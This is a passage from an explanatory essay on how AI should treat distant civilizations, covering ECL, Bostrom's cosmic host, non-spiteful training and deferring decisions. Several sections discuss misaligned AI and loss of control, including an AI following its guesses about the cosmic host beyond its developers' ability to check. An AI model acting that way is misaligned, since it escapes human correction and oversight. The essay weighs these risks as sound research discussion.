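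But our choice is also evidence about what agents who share our values will do, and each of them who cooperates gives something up. Suppose there are as many art lovers as suffering reducers, and everyone who cooperates loses one unit for their own cause and creates 100 for the other. If a suffering reducer's choice is equally strong evidence about art lovers and other suffering reducers, cooperation gains their cause 100 units for every unit it loses. If the evidence about art lovers is only a thousandth as strong, their cause gains a tenth of a unit for every unit it loses. Adding more agents of both kinds doesn't help, because the gains and losses grow in proportion.

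DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that we should plausibly expect much stronger links with agents who share our values than with agents who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this undermines ECL as a guide for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

Buhler had made a similar case in 2023, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Two agents whose decisions really are linked probably have a common origin, and that origin probably shaped their values as well. A woman deciding something after lunch is far more likely to choose as she would have before lunch than to choose as some unrelated alien does, even if the alien accepts the same decision theory. Buhler also doubts that we can find out what any linked aliens want, so we might pay for cooperation and get nothing back. (Buhler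 published the piece later, with a warning that it may not reflect his current views.)

Defenders of ECL reply that the choice is more abstract than this. An agent could commit to promoting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, and that decision looks much the same whatever the agent's own values are. One commenter on the answers to objections found this plausible enough to count in ECL's favor, but remained unconvinced.

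In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that our choices give at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people who don't share our values as about the choices of people who do. At exactly 10%, we should promote others' values when doing so benefits them more than ten times as much as it harms ours. Oesterheld's example easily exceeds that ratio, but many real choices wouldn't.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden also models how much ECL adds to the importance of making AI treat distant civilizations well. Finnveden guesses that without ECL, we would value a benefit to a random evolved civilization at about 18% of an equal benefit to our own values, because some civilizations share our values. If our links with civilizations that don't share our values are a third as strong as our links with those that do, ECL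 raises the 18% to about 45%, making this work about 2.5 times as important.

Finnveden calls these inputs terrible and suggests a range of 1.5 to 10 times. But if the links are a hundredth as strong instead of a third, the increase is only about 5%. Nobody has a good way to measure that ratio, so ECL is a weak reason to change anything about AI today. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* says ECL isn't currently one of the organization's research priorities.

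### Norms that others may already share

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that, apart from any bargains with other civilizations, we may owe their rules some respect. His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of alien superintelligences, people running a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because one could exist in so many ways.

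Members of the cosmic host may share norms, as members of a club or citizens of a country do. These norms could develop through contact, through members predicting each other's choices, or because advanced societies tend to end up with similar values. Bostrom thinks we would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect them. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way. And if there are moral truths, the host is more likely to know them than a young species with a troubled history.

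Bostrom therefore wants us to build AI that will be a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate, contribute to the common good and not insist on getting its way. It wouldn't decide for itself how much say it should have, since the existing order might give one vote per civilization or one per unit of energy. Bostrom adds that the host may dislike delays that make us less likely ever to build superintelligence, such as a worldwide ban that hardens over time. A leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety measures would concern it less.

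*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats the cosmic host as something that functions as God. The paper considers it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* is more skeptical and breaks Bostrom's idea into five assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. For the idea to hold, advanced civilizations have to be rational in some sense, and some have to be able to coordinate on a large scale. They also need stable preferences about the cosmos, those preferences have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligent AI has to be able to discover them. Many civilizations might not take part, because they are hiding, indifferent or dormant until the universe cools.

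The post also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect each other to follow it. If a rule holds only because someone powerful can easily impose it, we may have a selfish reason to obey, but our moral reason is much weaker.

Even if there is a host, we have very little idea what it wants. Bostrom suggests that it may want us to solve alignment, because misaligned AIs could have goals that require unlimited resources. But if most of the host's members are themselves misaligned AIs that share a single goal, they may prefer that we fail too. An AI instructed to obey the host could therefore justify almost anything, and its developers couldn't check its conclusions. It seems safer to build an AI that is cooperative and open to learning about the host's norms, but doesn't treat its guesses about them as orders.

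### Traits worth building in

Several traits would help an AI deal well with other civilizations, whether or not ECL works or a cosmic host exists. Each has a drawback or a risk.

| Trait | Reason for it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to bargain | Both sides gain when they care most about different things, and war wastes resources | Neighbors may cheat where nobody can check |
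| Goals that limited resources mostly satisfy | It has more to lose from war and can leave more for others | Neighbors may push it into worse deals |
| No spite | More peaceful agreements are acceptable to it | Others may expect it to give way |
| Refusal to make or reward threats | Threatening it doesn't pay | Someone may carry out a threat anyway |
| Concern for beings unlike humans | It has a reason to protect aliens and digital minds | Threateners can use that concern against it |

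We may need to make a deliberate effort to give AIs concern for beings unlike humans. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-loving aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones every year. An AI that cared only about intelligent beings might think this civilization was doing well, and would have no reason to bargain for better treatment of the victims. Distant civilizations might see us as we would see these aliens if we spread through space and still treated animals as we do now.

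Current language models seem to favor human-centered positions. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes early tests in which written constitutions did not easily shift selected models away from such positions, and different families of models settled on different views. These tests are evidence about what models say when asked, and a far more capable AI with real power might act differently.

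Removing spite is also difficult because an AI sometimes has to punish others to deter them. Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests to tell justified punishment from spite. They also consider the risk that others will offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful, but expect the effect to be fairly small, because the other side may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to a strategy.

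### If the AI is misaligned

A misaligned AI could also meet aliens, and Forethought lists traits that might make it a better neighbor even if we had no control over it. One is a lack of spite, and another is valuing each extra galaxy less than the last. A third is having "porous" values, Bostrom's term for goals that lend themselves to compromise, so that others can get much of what they want. The last is a decision theory that considers how its choices are linked to those of others, which might lead it to cooperate with civilizations it never meets.

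Finnveden gives two main reasons to care how such an AI treats aliens. Some aliens probably share many of our values, so we would want them to benefit from dealing with it. If evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) works, it gives us a reason to care about aliens who don't share those values too.

Humans might benefit as well. If distant civilizations wanted species like ours to survive, an AI that cooperated with them could have a reason to leave us a solar system. The AI would give up almost nothing, since a solar system is a negligible part of what it could reach. Finnveden thinks something like this is reasonably likely.

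Training that fails to align an AI may also fail to give it these traits, just as it may fail to give it goals that would keep it from expanding. Forethought replies that training could fail to align an AI but still give it the trait we want. Willingness to accept correction may be unnatural and very hard to train, while an absence of spite may be common under some kinds of training. Researchers could train some models only on zero-sum games and others on cooperative games as well, then test both in unfamiliar situations. Fine-tuning a model until it passes such tests might produce only a shallow fix.

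Macé and colleagues suggest changes to training that could make spite less likely:

- Score each AI on how well it does, not on whether it beats the others, since an AI can also beat others by harming them.
- Replace games in which one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills.
- Filter out human examples of pointless retaliation, which an AI might imitate.

This assumes that early training has a lasting effect on an AI's goals in at least some cases. Macé and colleagues are not confident that it does, but they think some of the changes take little enough effort to be worth pursuing anyway.

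### What can wait

By the Hanson model's estimates, our descendants won't meet another expanding civilization for at least 200 million years. If our AI accepts correction and reasons well, people and AIs who know far more than we do can decide how to treat aliens.

Oesterheld recommends letting the AI itself work out any compromise with distant civilizations. If we gave it what we took to be the aliens' values and ECL turned out to be mistaken, we would do much worse than if we had given it our own. An AI that started with our values could join a compromise if the argument held up, and stop if it discovered that nobody else was out there. We would still have to get its values right, because they would help determine the compromise.

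Oesterheld also thinks we should make sure the AI uses the right decision theory. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubts that humans will solve decision theory in time. They would prefer to make AI good at philosophy and let it solve the problem before it makes any decision this large. That seems wiser, since the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is still open.

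But people first have to make the AI good at philosophy. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled* argues that some work on making an AI-powered humanity wiser is urgent, where wisdom means careful moral reflection more than skill at forecasting.

Finnveden also defers most of these questions but sees two early mistakes that nobody can undo. One is to commit too soon. An AI might reason that whoever first makes an unbreakable demand for 90% of the disputed galaxies will get them, because the other side will have to settle for the rest. If both sides reason like this, they end up at war.

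An AI could also learn too much too early. In Hofstadter's game, once you know what the other players chose, your own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and you have no selfish reason to cooperate. An AI that studied distant civilizations in detail before deciding how to treat them might lose its reason to cooperate in the same way. Finnveden suggests it might help to steer early AI systems away from such questions until both humans and AIs can handle them better.

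Bostrom has a related worry about waiting. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether it will be stronger or weaker than its neighbors, and the stronger side could take 90 of 100 disputed galaxies. If each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before, it should prefer an even split to an even chance of getting 90 or 10. Once it learns that it is the stronger side, it no longer has this reason to split evenly. If we want our descendants to deal fairly with weaker civilizations, they have to care about fairness even when it no longer benefits them, so leaving them the decision isn't enough.

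Waiting to shape how an AI treats other civilizations makes sense only if someone can still correct the AI later. If we lose control of it, it may still have the traits it had at that point when it eventually meets aliens. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for traits that might survive a failure of alignment, such as a lack of spite. Work on these traits would also help long before any contact with aliens, because AIs from rival companies and countries will have to bargain with each other and with us.
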